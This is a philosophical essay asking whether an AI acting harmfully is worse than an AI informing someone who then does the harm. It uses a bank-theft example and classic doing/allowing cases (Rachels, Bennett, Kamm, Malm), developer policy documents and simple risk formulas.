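# Is it worse for an AI to act than to inform? Testing whether probability, counterfactual impact and human filtering explain the difference

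## What the claim says and what its terms mean

AI systems can contribute to harm by giving people information or by acting for them. Suppose a user wants to steal someone's savings. In one case, the user asks an AI assistant how to empty the victim's bank account, then follows its instructions. In the other, the user asks an AI agent, a system that can operate software as well as write text, to empty the account, and the agent does so using access it already has. The victim loses the same amount in both cases, but many people would judge that the agent did something worse. Anthropic includes a version of this judgment in the principles it uses to train its Claude models.

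The information–action asymmetry is the judgment that an AI does worse by performing a harmful action than by supplying information that a person uses to do the same harm. Three differences between the cases might explain this judgment. If the harm is theft, an agent with access to the money is more likely to get it than a user with a page of instructions. The instructions may also be available through a web search, whereas the access is not. And a user who has to commit the theft in person may lose their nerve or make a mistake. If these differences fully explain the asymmetry, acting is not worse in itself, and the asymmetry should disappear when they are absent, for instance when a user is sure to use a method that only the assistant could have provided. If they explain only part of it, a developer has a reason to hold agents to a stricter standard even in such cases.

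### The terms

Output is information if it leads to harm only when a person uses it to carry out the harmful step, and it is an action if it carries out that step itself. A language model produces text in both cases, so the difference lies in where the text goes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes a tool as a program that the assistant calls by addressing a message to it. A transfer order addressed to banking software is an action because the software executes it, while the same account number and amount addressed to a person are information. Code can be close to the border, since a script that drains an account counts as information as long as the user is the one who runs it, even though it leaves the user very little to do.

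Doing harm means bringing it about oneself, as the agent that empties the account does. Allowing harm means failing to prevent a harm that one could have prevented, as an AI does if it notices a theft in progress and stays silent. Enabling harm means contributing to it by supplying means or removing an obstacle, while something or someone else brings it about. The assistant that explains the method enables the theft. Because the assistant contributes to the harm and the silent AI does not, the large philosophical literature on doing and allowing does not automatically apply to enabling.

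*Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, an encyclopedia survey of the debate, separates the distinction between doing and allowing harm from several others that people confuse with it, including the distinction between making a harm certain and making it merely probable. If someone dies because a poisoner added small doses to their meals, the poisoner killed them, even if the poison had a 20% chance of failing. Likewise, an AI agent that tries to steal money by transferring it has stolen it if the transfer goes through, even if the transfer had a 20% chance of bouncing. An assistant that helps a user steal has only enabled the theft, even if the user was certain to succeed. Since the meanings of "doing" and "enabling" don't depend on probability, it is an open question whether probability explains the moral difference between them.

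The survey also warns against defining action by movement and against building a moral verdict into the definitions. An actor can spoil a performance by failing to turn up, so a person can do harm without moving, and "action" in the sense used above does not depend on movement. If killing were worse than letting die by definition, asking whether it is worse would be trivial. The definitions of informing and acting therefore have to leave open whether one is worse than the other.

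"Worse" can also mean two things: harder to justify, or more wrong when unjustified. The philosopher Warren Quinn, whose 1989 argument the survey reports, thought that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, because the right against being actively harmed takes more to override. It does not follow that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die. In Quinn's example, police can override a householder's right against entry more easily than ordinary citizens can, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Acting might likewise need stronger reasons than informing does, even if the two deserve equal condemnation when those reasons are missing. For AI systems, the question of justification is easier to address, because we can ask how good the reasons must be before a system goes ahead without deciding whether an AI can deserve blame.

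### The reductive view and its denial

Three factors matter for the view under test. The probability of harm is how likely the harm is, given what the AI contributes. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the AI's help and what would have happened without it, which is small when the same help is available elsewhere. Human filtering is the opportunity for a person to reject the AI's contribution, correct it, or fail to carry it out before harm occurs.

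The reductive view is that the information–action asymmetry comes wholly from differences in these factors. Suppose an AI contributes to the same harm in two cases, once by informing and once by acting. On the reductive view, the cases do not differ morally if the probability of harm, the counterfactual impact and the human filtering are equal, and nothing else that plainly matters differs, such as what the AI knew or whether the victim consented. Anyone who denies the view holds that a moral difference, called the residual difference, remains in at least one such pair.

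One convincing pair of cases in which the three factors are equal but acting is still worse than informing would refute the reductive view. Everyday cases in which acting is worse do not refute it, however many there are, because the factors differ in those cases. A defender of the view can therefore agree that acting is nearly always worse in practice, and can even want developers to train models on that rule of thumb. An opponent can give the three factors great weight and think the remaining difference is small, perhaps only enough to break a tie.

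Human filtering can be equal in the two cases, even though information has to pass through a person and action does not. For example, an agent can prepare the bank transfer and wait for the user to press a button before making it, which gives the user a chance to back out. A human decision might also matter for reasons unrelated to its chance of stopping the harm. An intervening agent, meaning a person whose free choice stands between someone's contribution and the harm, may take over some of the responsibility just by choosing. That effect, if it exists, is not filtering as defined above, so it is a candidate explanation for the residual difference.

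Nobody appears to have defended exactly this three-factor version in print, but James Rachels made a well-known argument of the same form in 1975. He compared a killing with a letting die in two otherwise similar cases and concluded that killing is no worse in itself, so if typical killings are worse, other factors must be responsible. The reductive view applies this reasoning to acting and informing and specifies the other factors, but Rachels was not writing about informing, and it would be wrong to attribute the view to him. According to *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge conduct by its outcomes, hold that doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree. Consequentialists would probably find some reduction attractive, but not necessarily this one, because outcomes include things the three factors leave out, such as the loss of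 public trust when people learn that an AI agent has robbed somebody.

### What the developers have written

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic on 21 January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-access models. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority over its other guidance. It states that "direct harms are generally considered worse than facilitated harms", where a facilitated harm is one that comes about through the free actions of a third party. This does not make facilitated harm acceptable, since Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid it. The constitution singles out direct help with chemical or biological weapons as a case where the hazard of information can outweigh the value of sharing it.

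A list follows of what bears on the weight of a potential harm:

- the probability that harm results at all
- the counterfactual impact of what Claude does, for example if the information is freely available
- how severe the harm is, and how reversible
- how many people it affects
- whether Claude is the proximate cause
- whether there was consent
- how far Claude is responsible, for example if someone deceived it
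- how vulnerable the people involved are

Askell and colleagues explain proximate cause as whether Claude caused the harm directly or assisted a human who did. This is nearly the same as the distinction between acting and informing.

The constitution reads more naturally as non-reductive, though its list of factors is weak evidence for a philosophical position, because a practical checklist can contain overlapping items without a theory behind them. The list has separate entries for probability and counterfactual impact, so an entry for proximate cause would be redundant if proximate cause mattered only through those two. A defender of the reductive view could reply that the third factor, human filtering, has no entry, and that "proximate cause" might be meant to cover it, since a harm that has to pass through a human passes through somebody who could stop it. But "free actions" is an odd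 phrase to choose if the only concern is the chance that somebody backs out. It fits better with a concern about who is answerable for the harm.

OpenAI has made a related but narrower distinction. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) discusses tips for deterring shoplifters and classes using those tips to shoplift as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". This places the fault with the person who uses the tips, but doesn't compare the case to one in which an AI does the stealing.

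The October 2025 Model Spec comes closer to a comparison. It permits the assistant to translate, summarise or reformat sensitive material that the user has supplied, because someone who already has the material gains little from a new version of it. OpenAI adds that the permission "only applies to information, not actions", so the assistant may not perform a prohibited action merely because it is a "translation" of the user's content. This limit has a simple reductive explanation in terms of counterfactual impact. Rewording a plan for a theft changes little if the user already has the plan, but carrying it out would bring about a theft that has not yet happened. The permission therefore ends roughly where the assistant's counterfactual impact is no longer low.

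Another rule in the same document fits the three factors less well. If a user says they are building a spherical bomb and asks for its volume, the assistant should refuse, although it may do the same calculation for a user who mentions a bomb without any intent to build one. Counterfactual impact can explain little of this refusal, since the formula is in any schoolbook. OpenAI's reason is that helping someone who has stated an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse that purpose. So at least one developer lets something beyond the three factors count against informing. The example does not show whether anything beyond them counts against acting *more than* informing.

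The 2025 Spec has further rules for actions. The assistant must stay within a scope agreed with the user, keep side effects small, and prefer steps that it can easily reverse. These rules mainly guard against misunderstandings and nasty surprises, and they do much to preserve human filtering by giving people the chance to approve a step beforehand or undo it later.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values, including harm minimization. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises harm minimization as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the rule on side effects, which previously nobody outside OpenAI could do, and that a new passage bars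 the model from getting round prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. That passage slightly weakens the asymmetry, because under it a model may not bring about indirectly what it is forbidden to do itself.

### The financial adviser and the locksmith

Askell and colleagues support their ranking with two comparisons from human life. In one, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. This is plausible, but it has no bearing on the difference between informing and acting, because both advisers move the money and differ only in whether they were told to. One sentence of the constitution claims both that uninstructed conduct has to meet a higher standard than instructed conduct and that direct harm is worse than facilitated harm. The advisers illustrate only the claim about instructions.

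The two distinctions are independent. An agent can empty an account because a user told it to or on its own initiative, and an assistant can explain how to do it in answer to a question or without being asked. In the bank example, the user makes a request in both cases, so instruction is held constant. In the adviser comparison, the client who gives the instruction is also the one who loses the money, so consent matters in a way it does not when the money belongs to a stranger.

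The locksmith comparison addresses the right subject. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a student who then breaks into a house. Almost everyone will agree, including people who accept the reductive view, because the two cases differ on all three factors.

The two cases differ in probability, because a locksmith who sets out to burgle a house will very likely get in, while one who teaches a roomful of hobbyists runs only a small risk that one of them will turn burglar. The example stipulates that a student did, but the risks still differed when each locksmith chose what to do. Counterfactual impact also differs. Without the burgling locksmith there would probably have been no burglary that night, whereas the student could have learned from another class or a video, or broken a window instead. Human filtering differs too, because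 the student had time to reconsider between the lesson and the break-in, and might have failed to open the lock. The burgling locksmith's plan did not depend on anyone else's decision or skill.

The burglar also means to break in, while the teacher presumably doesn't know what the student is planning, and the class benefits the other students. Because so much varies at once, the verdict that the burglar is worse is equally consistent with the reductive view and its denial. The bank example as it stands has the same problem, because the agent has access and the user may not, and the user can still give up. Telling the two positions apart requires a matched pair, two cases that differ only in the factor being tested. The teacher would have to be standing at the victim's door, knowingly coaching a student who is as sure to get in as the burglar was and who has no other way of learning how.

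## How matched cases test whether a factor matters in itself

James Rachels built the best-known matched pair in moral philosophy to attack a rule of medical ethics. In 1973 the American Medical Association adopted a statement that let doctors stop extraordinary treatment of a dying patient but condemned mercy killing. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) thought many people accepted this rule because they believed killing was worse in itself than letting die. To test that belief, he wanted two cases that differed only in whether a person killed someone or let them die.

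In Rachels's pair of cases, Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He goes into the bathroom while the boy is in the bath, drowns him, and makes the death look like an accident. Jones stands to gain in the same way and goes in with the same plan, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches, ready to push the boy's head back under if he has to, and the boy drowns without his help. Rachels thought that neither man behaved better than the other, since both wanted the child dead for money, and that it would be no defence for Jones to say he had only let the boy die.

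### From one pair to a general claim

In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Smith's conduct differs from Jones's only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's conduct is no worse than Jones's.
3. So the difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in this pair.
4. If that difference mattered in itself, it would make a moral difference in every pair that is otherwise alike.
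5. So killing is not worse in itself than letting die.
6. So when a killing is worse than a letting die, something else makes it worse.

Rachels does not spell out the fourth step, but he needs it to get from the bathroom cases to a conclusion about killing in general. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1980) defended this step in his lectures *Morality and Consequences* by separating basic reasons from derivative ones. The reason not to stay up late is derivative, because it lapses when there is nothing to do the next day. A person's loneliness and unhappiness give a basic reason, because they always count against a state of affairs. Bennett argued that a basic reason does not depend on circumstances, so whatever is ever a basic reason is always one.

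Rachels also offered an explanation for why killing seems worse than letting die. He argued that most killings people hear about are murders reported in newspapers, while most cases of letting die they hear about involve humane doctors. People therefore come to think killing is worse in itself, although the difference lies in the motives. The reductive view needs a similar explanation for AI, in which probability, counterfactual impact and human filtering take the place of motive.

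### Whether Smith and Jones are a fair match

The philosopher Scott Hill pointed out in 2018 that Jones had a choice between killing the boy and letting him die, but Smith did not, because the boy was in no danger until Smith attacked him. Hill added a third case, in which a man finds his cousin already drowning but insists on drowning the boy himself instead of letting him die. Hill finds this worse than what Jones did, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

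But the man who insists on killing seems to want something besides the inheritance. Another philosopher, Zak Kopeikin, removed this extra desire by having two men each find the child unconscious in the water and toss a coin. One gets heads and holds the child under, and the other gets tails and watches. Kopeikin sees no moral difference between them. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, shares this reaction but distrusts it, because people see less difference between two acts when luck is obvious. Suppose two drunk drivers mount the same kerb in the same way and only one hits a family. If we dwell on the luck, their acts start to seem the same, although only one driver killed anybody. If the coin toss has this effect, the two men would seem alike whether or not killing is worse, so the case can't show whether killing the child is worse than letting it die.

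Hill also replies to the point about the extra desire by asking why it would be worse to prefer killing if killing is no worse than letting die. Nobody thinks less of a murderer for insisting on wearing a green T-shirt. This reply is weaker than the one about luck. A boy who treads on every crack in the pavement because he believes it will break his mother's back has a horrible motive, although the cracks are harmless. Similarly, a man who thinks killing is worse, and chooses it partly because he thinks so, has a worse motive whether or not he is right. Hill's third case therefore doesn't establish that killing is worse. His complaint about options still holds, and it applies directly to AI. A chatbot with no tools could not have emptied the bank account, so comparing it with an agent that did repeats Rachels's mistake.

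The philosopher Frances Kamm doubts that the two men are morally equal. Suppose that imposing a loss on the man responsible could bring the child back to life. According to *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kamm holds that it would be permissible to kill Smith to bring the child back, but not to kill Jones.

Not everybody will share that judgment, and a defender of Rachels could accept it without giving up much, because what a person owes after a harm doesn't always depend on how badly they behaved. Someone who faints and falls through a neighbour's window has done nothing wrong, but may still owe the neighbour for the glass. But Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference, and who must make up for a loss is a moral question. If Kamm is right, Rachels has shown at most that the two men are equally to blame. Similarly, two AI systems might do equal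 wrong in helping with a theft, even though the developer of the one that moved the money owes the victim more.

### Whether moral factors add up

Rachels's method gives a different answer with other cases. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard describes a mountain rescue worker who is driving two injured people to hospital when she sees a boulder rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. If she stops to free him, her passengers will die, so she may drive on. If instead the boulder is blocking the road and she can get through only by pushing it onto Charlie, she may not push it, although the choice is again between one death and two. By Rachels's reasoning, this pair would prove that doing harm is worse in itself than allowing it, which contradicts the conclusion he drew from the bathtub pair.

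In a 1988 paper, Shelly Kagan traced the problem to the fourth step. He argued that a factor that matters in one setting may not matter in another, and that assuming otherwise treats the moral status of an act as a sum to which each factor adds a fixed amount. He asked why the factors should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way. Other kinds of value are not always additive. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives the example of a knife and fork, which are very useful together and much less useful apart.

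In the judgments that philosophers report about doing and allowing harm, factors seem to combine more like a product than a sum. Malm (1991), in *Between the Horns of the Negative-Positive Duty Debate*, compares someone who restarts a machine that will crush a child with someone who fails to stop such a machine, each out of curiosity about how flat a person can be. The two seem equally bad. In another pair of cases, two photographers each use the cheaper of two chemicals to save a dollar. One produces a gas that kills a person next door, and the other fails to produce a gas that would have saved someone. These two also seem equally bad.

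The verdict changes when avoiding the death requires a large sacrifice. Malm imagines two professional quarterbacks driving down an icy hill, each of whom knows that braking will put his car in a ditch and leave him walking with a cane for life. One runs over a man who has passed out in the road. The other drives past a man who is bleeding to death beside it. Malm says that running the man over is clearly wrong, while driving past is at least less blameworthy and might even be permissible. These are one philosopher's judgments, which Malm assumes readers share, but there is a clear contrast between the cases that require a small sacrifice and those that require a large one.

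Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A death counts 100 points against an act, and any sacrifice the agent would have had to make to avoid the death counts as an excuse, which subtracts points. Smith and Jones would have had to sacrifice nothing, and each quarterback would have had to make a sacrifice worth 60 points. Under an additive rule, doing harm adds a fixed penalty of 20 points. Under a multiplicative rule, there is no fixed penalty, but doing harm reduces the excuse to a tenth of its value, so a sacrifice worth 60 points subtracts only 6.

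| | Kills, additive rule | Lets die, additive rule | Kills, multiplicative rule | Lets die, multiplicative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub (cost 0) | 100 − 0 + 20 = 120 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 − 0 = 100 |
| Icy hill (cost 60) | 100 − 60 + 20 = 60 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 6 = 94 | 100 − 60 = 40 |

Under the additive rule, the gap is 20 in both pairs, so a single pair with no gap would show that the penalty is zero everywhere. Under the multiplicative rule, the gap is 0 in the bathtub pair and 54 in the hill pair. Someone who looked only at the bathtub pair would conclude that killing is no worse than letting die, which is false in the hill pair.

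Kamm calls the general idea that a property can behave differently in different contexts the Principle of Contextual Interaction. Bennett had complained that views of this kind offered only an analogy with chemistry, where a compound has properties that its elements lack, and nothing clear enough to discuss. That objection does not apply to the multiplicative rule, which is clear enough to discuss even if it has other faults.

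A better reply in defence of addition is that apparent interactions come from picking the wrong factors. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, discusses a runner for whom heat and rain are each a reason to stay at home, but who finds heat less unpleasant when it rains. Suppose the runner should go out if it is both hot and wet, or neither, but not if it is only one of them. Each factor scores 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, heat has weight *a* and rain has weight *b*, and a negative total means staying at home. Staying in when it is hot and dry requires *a* − *b* < 0, and staying in when it is cool and wet requires −*a* + *b* < 0. Adding these gives 0 < 0, so no choice of weights works. But the runner cares about heat and rain only because of the discomfort they cause, and a single weight for discomfort is enough. Keeling accepts that replies like this can save addition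 from such examples, but argues that addition fails for other reasons. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats addition as a constraint on how we think about value, so that if our values do not seem to add up, we should conclude that we haven't yet found the ultimate ones.

If we apply this reply to the icy hill, perhaps running the man over is worse because the quarterback makes somebody else bear a loss that would have been his own. That factor is missing in the bathtub, where there was no loss to shift, and when the other quarterback drives past. Its weight could simply add to that of the other factors. Rachels would then be right that killing is not worse *in itself*, but killing would still be worse than letting die in a large class of cases, for a reason unrelated to motive.

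The reductive view about AI allows for only three factors, so finding a fourth would refute it, whether that factor is acting itself or something that only acting can involve. One properly matched pair in which acting is worse is enough to refute the view, but a pair in which acting is no worse gives it only limited support, because a fourth factor may happen to make no difference in that setting.

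A pair of cases in which acting is worse can mislead too, if the cases differ in a way nobody has noticed. Bennett illustrates this with two cases. Most people think that a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to save five with the organs, but that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In both cases, the agent must either do something that causes one death or let five people die. Since the verdicts differ, something other than that contrast must affect the verdict in at least one of them.

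### Excuses, and pairs without villains

Warren Quinn used the police break-in to distinguish how hard an act is to justify from how bad it is when unjustified. This distinction also counts against Rachels's argument. Quinn held that blame for violating a right depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily other considerations can override the right. Smith and Jones have the same motive and expect the same harm, and neither has any justification. So we should expect them to be equally to blame even if killing needs a far better justification than letting die.

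This objection is the most damaging because Rachels extends his verdict on two greedy cousins to doctors. He says that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons. But the doctors, unlike the cousins, have a justification to offer. The medical association and its critics disagreed about whether that justification is good enough for killing as well as for letting die, and the cousins' case can't settle that disagreement.

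A simpler worry about using villains is that we may be unable to detect a small moral difference next to a very large wrong. Woollard quotes the philosopher Richard Trammell, who compares this to two wines that may taste the same once each is mixed with the very astringent juice of green persimmons. Bennett shared this worry, although he thought Rachels's conclusion was true, and he tried to build a pair of cases without villains.

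In Bennett's pair, a village in southern Africa is about to lose its water and needs a well. In one story he could pay for the well with a tenth of his income until he retires, and he doesn't. In the other he is about to lose a tenth of his income and can make up the loss by suing for money from a trust fund that would otherwise pay for the well. He matches the stories in detail, including how he came to know of the village, whether anyone else will help, and whether each side is losing something or merely failing to gain it. He invites the reader to vary how much the money matters to him and how much the well matters to the village. He expects most people to find that keeping the money becomes acceptable at about the same point in both stories.

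Varying the stakes improves on Rachels because it tests how much justification each kind of conduct needs, but the pair of cases is less convincing. Bennett will win if he sues, so the villagers lose only money to which he has a good legal claim. Kamm argues that letting someone die can be easier to accept than killing partly because the victim loses only what they would have had with the agent's help, and that some killings share this feature. The lawsuit roughly shares it too. Suing may be morally equal to not giving only because it resembles not giving, which would tell us little about doing harm in general.

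### Bennett's explanation by difficulty of avoidance

Bennett supported his case with an analysis of the difference between making something happen and letting it happen. Without the moral overtones, he argued, the difference lies in how many of a person's options would lead to the result. Suppose a vehicle is rolling towards a cliff. If John kicks away a rock that would have stopped it, almost anything else he might have done would have left the vehicle safe. If he merely fails to put a rock in its path, almost anything else he might have done would also have led to its destruction. Bennett thought it obvious that this difference could not matter morally, since nobody is less to blame for a disaster just because most of the alternatives would also have led to it.

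Bennett then had to explain why doing harm seems worse than failing to prevent it. A person can usually avoid doing a particular harm by ruling out a few of the many things they could do. To prevent a harm, they have to do one of a few specific things, all of which may be painful, expensive or dull. Bennett compares this to the difference between being banished from Liechtenstein and being banished to it. It is worse to be responsible for a harm that was easy to avoid than for one that was very hard to avoid, and the harms people do are usually easier to avoid than the ones they fail to prevent. Bennett says that when the difficulty is the same, there is no moral difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it.

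The reductive view of AI has the same structure, and Bennett's earlier paper *Whatever the Consequences* comes even closer to it. The paper lists the things that lead us to call a death part of what someone did and not just a consequence of it. Bennett thinks some of them matter morally, such as whether the person expected the death, how inevitable it was, and whether they were aiming at it, but that immediacy does not. By immediacy he means a short delay, a short distance and a simple causal chain with few objects in between. He thinks immediacy only seems to matter because immediate results are usually also expected or inevitable. A defender of the reductive view would say much the same about proximate cause.

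Difficulty of avoidance is hard to square with the judgments it is supposed to explain. Each quarterback would have to give up his career to avoid the death, yet running the man over seems worse. Quinn devised a pair of cases that is even harder for Bennett to explain. In one, dust will settle and set off an explosion that kills Bill unless Henry moves. In the other, any movement by Henry will set off a detector and kill Bill. In each case, Henry can save five other people only by doing what leads to Bill's death. Quinn thought that Henry may keep still and let Bill die, but may not move and kill him. In both cases, five people die if Henry spares Bill. Sparing Bill is physically harder when Henry has to stay perfectly still, yet that is the case in which causing Bill's death seems wrong.

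Bennett could reject these verdicts, and he was willing to let a good argument change his moral views. But he can't explain them by the burden of avoiding the harm, because that burden is the same in both cases of each pair. His account fits typical cases well but has trouble when this factor is equal. The three-factor explanation of the information–action asymmetry needs to be tested in the same way.

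Proponents of the reductive view cannot use difficulty of avoidance to explain why it would be worse for an AI system to act than to inform. The system can refuse to explain how to commit a theft as easily as it can refuse to commit one, so if acting is worse, some other factor must account for the difference.

### Rules for a fair test

A fair test of whether acting is worse than informing would put the same AI system in two versions of one situation. In both, the system has access to the victim's account and the information needed to empty it, so it could either explain the method or make the transfer. One user asks for instructions and the other asks for the transfer, so the request explains what the system does without any need for a random choice or a desire to cause harm. The system complies for the same purpose in both versions and has the same information about the user's plan. The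 victim loses the same amount and is equally likely to recover it.

Malm's list of what has to be equal includes the motive, the amount of harm and the agent's certainty that the harm will follow. It also includes factors that are easier to forget, such as whether the agent had planned the act, what the agent would have had to give up to refrain, and whether the agent had a conflicting duty. An AI system might have such a duty if its operator, the business deploying it, has told it to carry out users' requests but not to give lessons in banking security.

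It is not obvious whether matched cases may differ in ways that result from the contrast being tested. Hill offers two definitions of a properly matched pair. On the stricter one, the cases are as similar as they can be while one is a killing and the other a letting die. On the looser one, they may also differ in ways that are *due to* that difference. The looser definition would invalidate a test of the reductive view. If information is less likely to lead to harm because a person has to use it, the lower probability is due to the difference between informing and acting, so the cases would count as matched even though probability, one of the three factors, was unequal. The stricter definition is the right one here because probability, counterfactual impact and human filtering can all be made equal while one system informs and the other acts.

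One pair of cases is not enough, because the remaining difference might vanish in some settings, as the gap did in the bathtub case. The pairs should include both petty and ruinous thefts, and cases with some reason to help as well as cases with none. They should also be believable, because a reader who cannot accept that the user is certain to succeed will keep judging as if the user might fail.

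Each pair then raises four questions:

- Would it be wrong for the system to go ahead in both versions, or in only one?
- If it goes ahead wrongly in both, does anyone, such as the developer, deserve more blame when it acts than when it informs?
- How good a reason would it take to make going ahead right? If the user wants a relative's savings to pay for an urgent operation, we can make the operation more and more urgent and see whether explaining becomes acceptable before transferring does.
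- Who owes the victim repayment, and does the developer owe more if its system moved the money?

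## How much acting raises the probability of harm

A fair test keeps the probability of harm equal in both versions of a case, so we need a way to calculate it. The relevant measure for the AI's choice is the added risk, which is the probability of harm if the AI helps minus the probability if it refuses. For the bank theft, we can calculate this by tracing each step from the request to the loss of someone's savings.

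### From a request to a theft

Suppose many people send an AI system the same request about emptying a bank account. Most are curious, work in security, or want to know whether their own savings are safe, but a share *m* of all the requesters intend to steal. The system can't tell them apart, so it has to treat everyone alike. If we assume the harmless requesters never steal, all the risk comes from the share *m*.

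If the system refuses, a few would-be thieves will succeed anyway, perhaps with a search engine or another chatbot. Let *r* be the chance that a would-be thief succeeds after a refusal. A refused request then leads to a theft with probability *mr*.

If the system explains the method, a would-be thief still has to go ahead, which has chance *c*, and then has to succeed, which has chance *e*. The probability of a theft is now *mce*, and subtracting the probability after a refusal gives:

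added risk of informing = *mce* − *mr* = *m*(*ce* − *r*)

If the system makes the transfer itself, let *a* be the chance that any human approval step lets the transfer through, and *s* the agent's chance of success once it has. Without an approval step, *a* is 1. So:

added risk of acting = *mas* − *mr* = *m*(*as* − *r*)

Both formulas leave out the possibility that a thief who gets help and then fails or backs out will return to the search engine. They also describe a single harm of fixed size. If agents stole more per theft than people did, we would have to multiply each added risk by the amount lost.

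Some invented numbers show how the formulas work. Let *m* = 0.01, *r* = 0.08, *c* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.2, and let the agent act without approval (*a* = 1) and succeed four times in five (*s* = 0.8). Out of 10,000 requests, 100 come from would-be thieves. If the system refuses them all, 8 steal anyway. If it explains the method, 50 go ahead and 10 succeed. If it makes the transfers, 80 succeed. Informing therefore adds 2 thefts and acting adds 72:

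- informing: 0.01 × (0.5 × 0.2 − 0.08) = 0.0002
- acting: 0.01 × (1 × 0.8 − 0.08) = 0.0072

Acting adds 36 times as much risk as informing. That gap is large enough to explain why the agent's developer should worry more about transfers than about explanations, without assuming that acting is worse in itself.

But the figure of 36 depends heavily on *r*. If nobody could steal without help, informing would add 10 thefts and acting 80, a ratio of only 8. If 9 in 100 could steal without help, informing would add 1 and acting 71, a ratio of 71. Acting adds 70 more thefts than informing in every case, because *r* cancels out in the subtraction, leaving *m*(*as* − *ce*). This difference is therefore a steadier guide than the ratio to how much worse acting is.

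If the agent succeeds in only one of every ten attempts (*s* = 0.1), it completes 10 thefts for the 100 would-be thieves, the same number that the explanation leads to. The added risk is then 0.0002 either way, so the reductive view implies no moral difference between informing and acting.

Some readers will still feel a difference, because half of the thieves who got an explanation backed out, whereas nobody had a chance to stop the agent. We can remove that contrast too by supposing that a better agent succeeds one time in five but waits for the user to press a button, and that half the would-be thieves back out at that point. Then *a* equals *c* and *s* equals *e*.

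| What the system does | Chance that it goes ahead | Chance of success | Thefts per 100 would-be thieves | Added risk per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | – | – | 8 | 0 |
| Explains the method | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.0002 |
| Acts, capable agent | 1 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.0072 |
| Acts, clumsy agent | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.0002 |
| Acts after the user confirms | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.0002 |

### What the formula already counts

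Human filtering is already part of the calculation. A thief's chance to back out after reading the explanation lowers *c*, a chance to cancel the transfer lowers *a*, and the possibility that the thief botches the theft lowers *e*. If someone says that acting is worse both because it is more likely to lead to harm and because no human can stop the theft, they count the human twice, unless the human matters for some reason other than the chance of stopping it.

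Counting users' changes of mind twice can produce absurd results. The figure of 10 thefts per 100 would-be thieves after an explanation already leaves out those who decided against stealing. If we halved it because half the users will decide against stealing, we would get 5, which is fewer than the 8 that follow a refusal, and explaining how to steal would appear to prevent thefts.

If "proximate cause" in Anthropic's list is meant to cover human filtering, a model that weighed it separately from probability would double-count the chance that the person backs out. So if the two entries are supposed to be independent, proximate cause has to mean something else.

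The formula also accounts for counterfactual impact by subtracting *r*, the chance that the theft happens after a refusal. If the same person wants to commit the same theft, *r* is the same whether the system refuses to explain or refuses to make the transfer, because in both cases they can still search the web and still have no agent. People often say that explaining is less serious than acting because the explanation is already on the web, whereas nobody else would make the transfer. These facts affect *ce* and *as* rather than giving explanations a higher *r* than transfers. The explanation matters less because the web's contents bring *ce* close to *r*, while an agent that nobody else offers matters more because *as* is far above *r*.

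In everyday use, the people who ask for the two kinds of help will differ. People who want a stranger's account emptied for them may be less able to do it themselves than people who only want a hint, so their *r* may be lower. The share who intend harm, *m*, probably differs even more. Many people have an innocent reason to ask how thieves empty accounts, but few have one for asking an agent to empty a stranger's account. If *m* were 0.01 for the question and 0.2 for the transfer, acting would add 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144 to the probability of harm, which is 720 times what explaining would add. Much of the everyday asymmetry could come from who is asking, so a matched pair has to keep the askers the same.

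For a harm of a given size, then, all three factors combine into one number. Defenders of the reductive view should welcome this, because it makes the view simpler and gives it definite predictions. It also leaves the view open to objection wherever the number omits something. For example, one might deny that an AI may subtract *r* when a second wrongdoer was ready to do the same harm (the problem of pre-emption). The formula also omits thefts that nobody asked for, such as an agent emptying the wrong account by mistake, which a human check might catch.

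### Why contributors usually impose less risk

*Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) gives a general reason to expect *ce* to be lower than the risk of the harmful act. It compares an upstream actor, who enables a wrong, with the downstream actor who commits it. In one case, a woman lends her car to a friend, knowing that the friend wants it for an illegal street race, and the friend hits a pedestrian. Lending the car raises the chance of the race by *n*₁, and racing raises the chance of an injury by *n*₂. The lender therefore imposes a risk of *n*₁ × *n*₂, which is smaller than *n*₂ unless the race was certain. If, for illustration, *n*₁ is 90% and *n*₂ is 10%, the lender imposes a 9% risk and the driver a 10% risk.

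The legal scholar Sanford Kadish had made the same observation about criminal law, that a harm becomes less probable if it requires a second person to act. Bazargan-Forward accepts that this partly explains why the driver seems worse than the lender. But he gives a counterexample, credited to a referee, in which the upstream actor imposes the greater risk.

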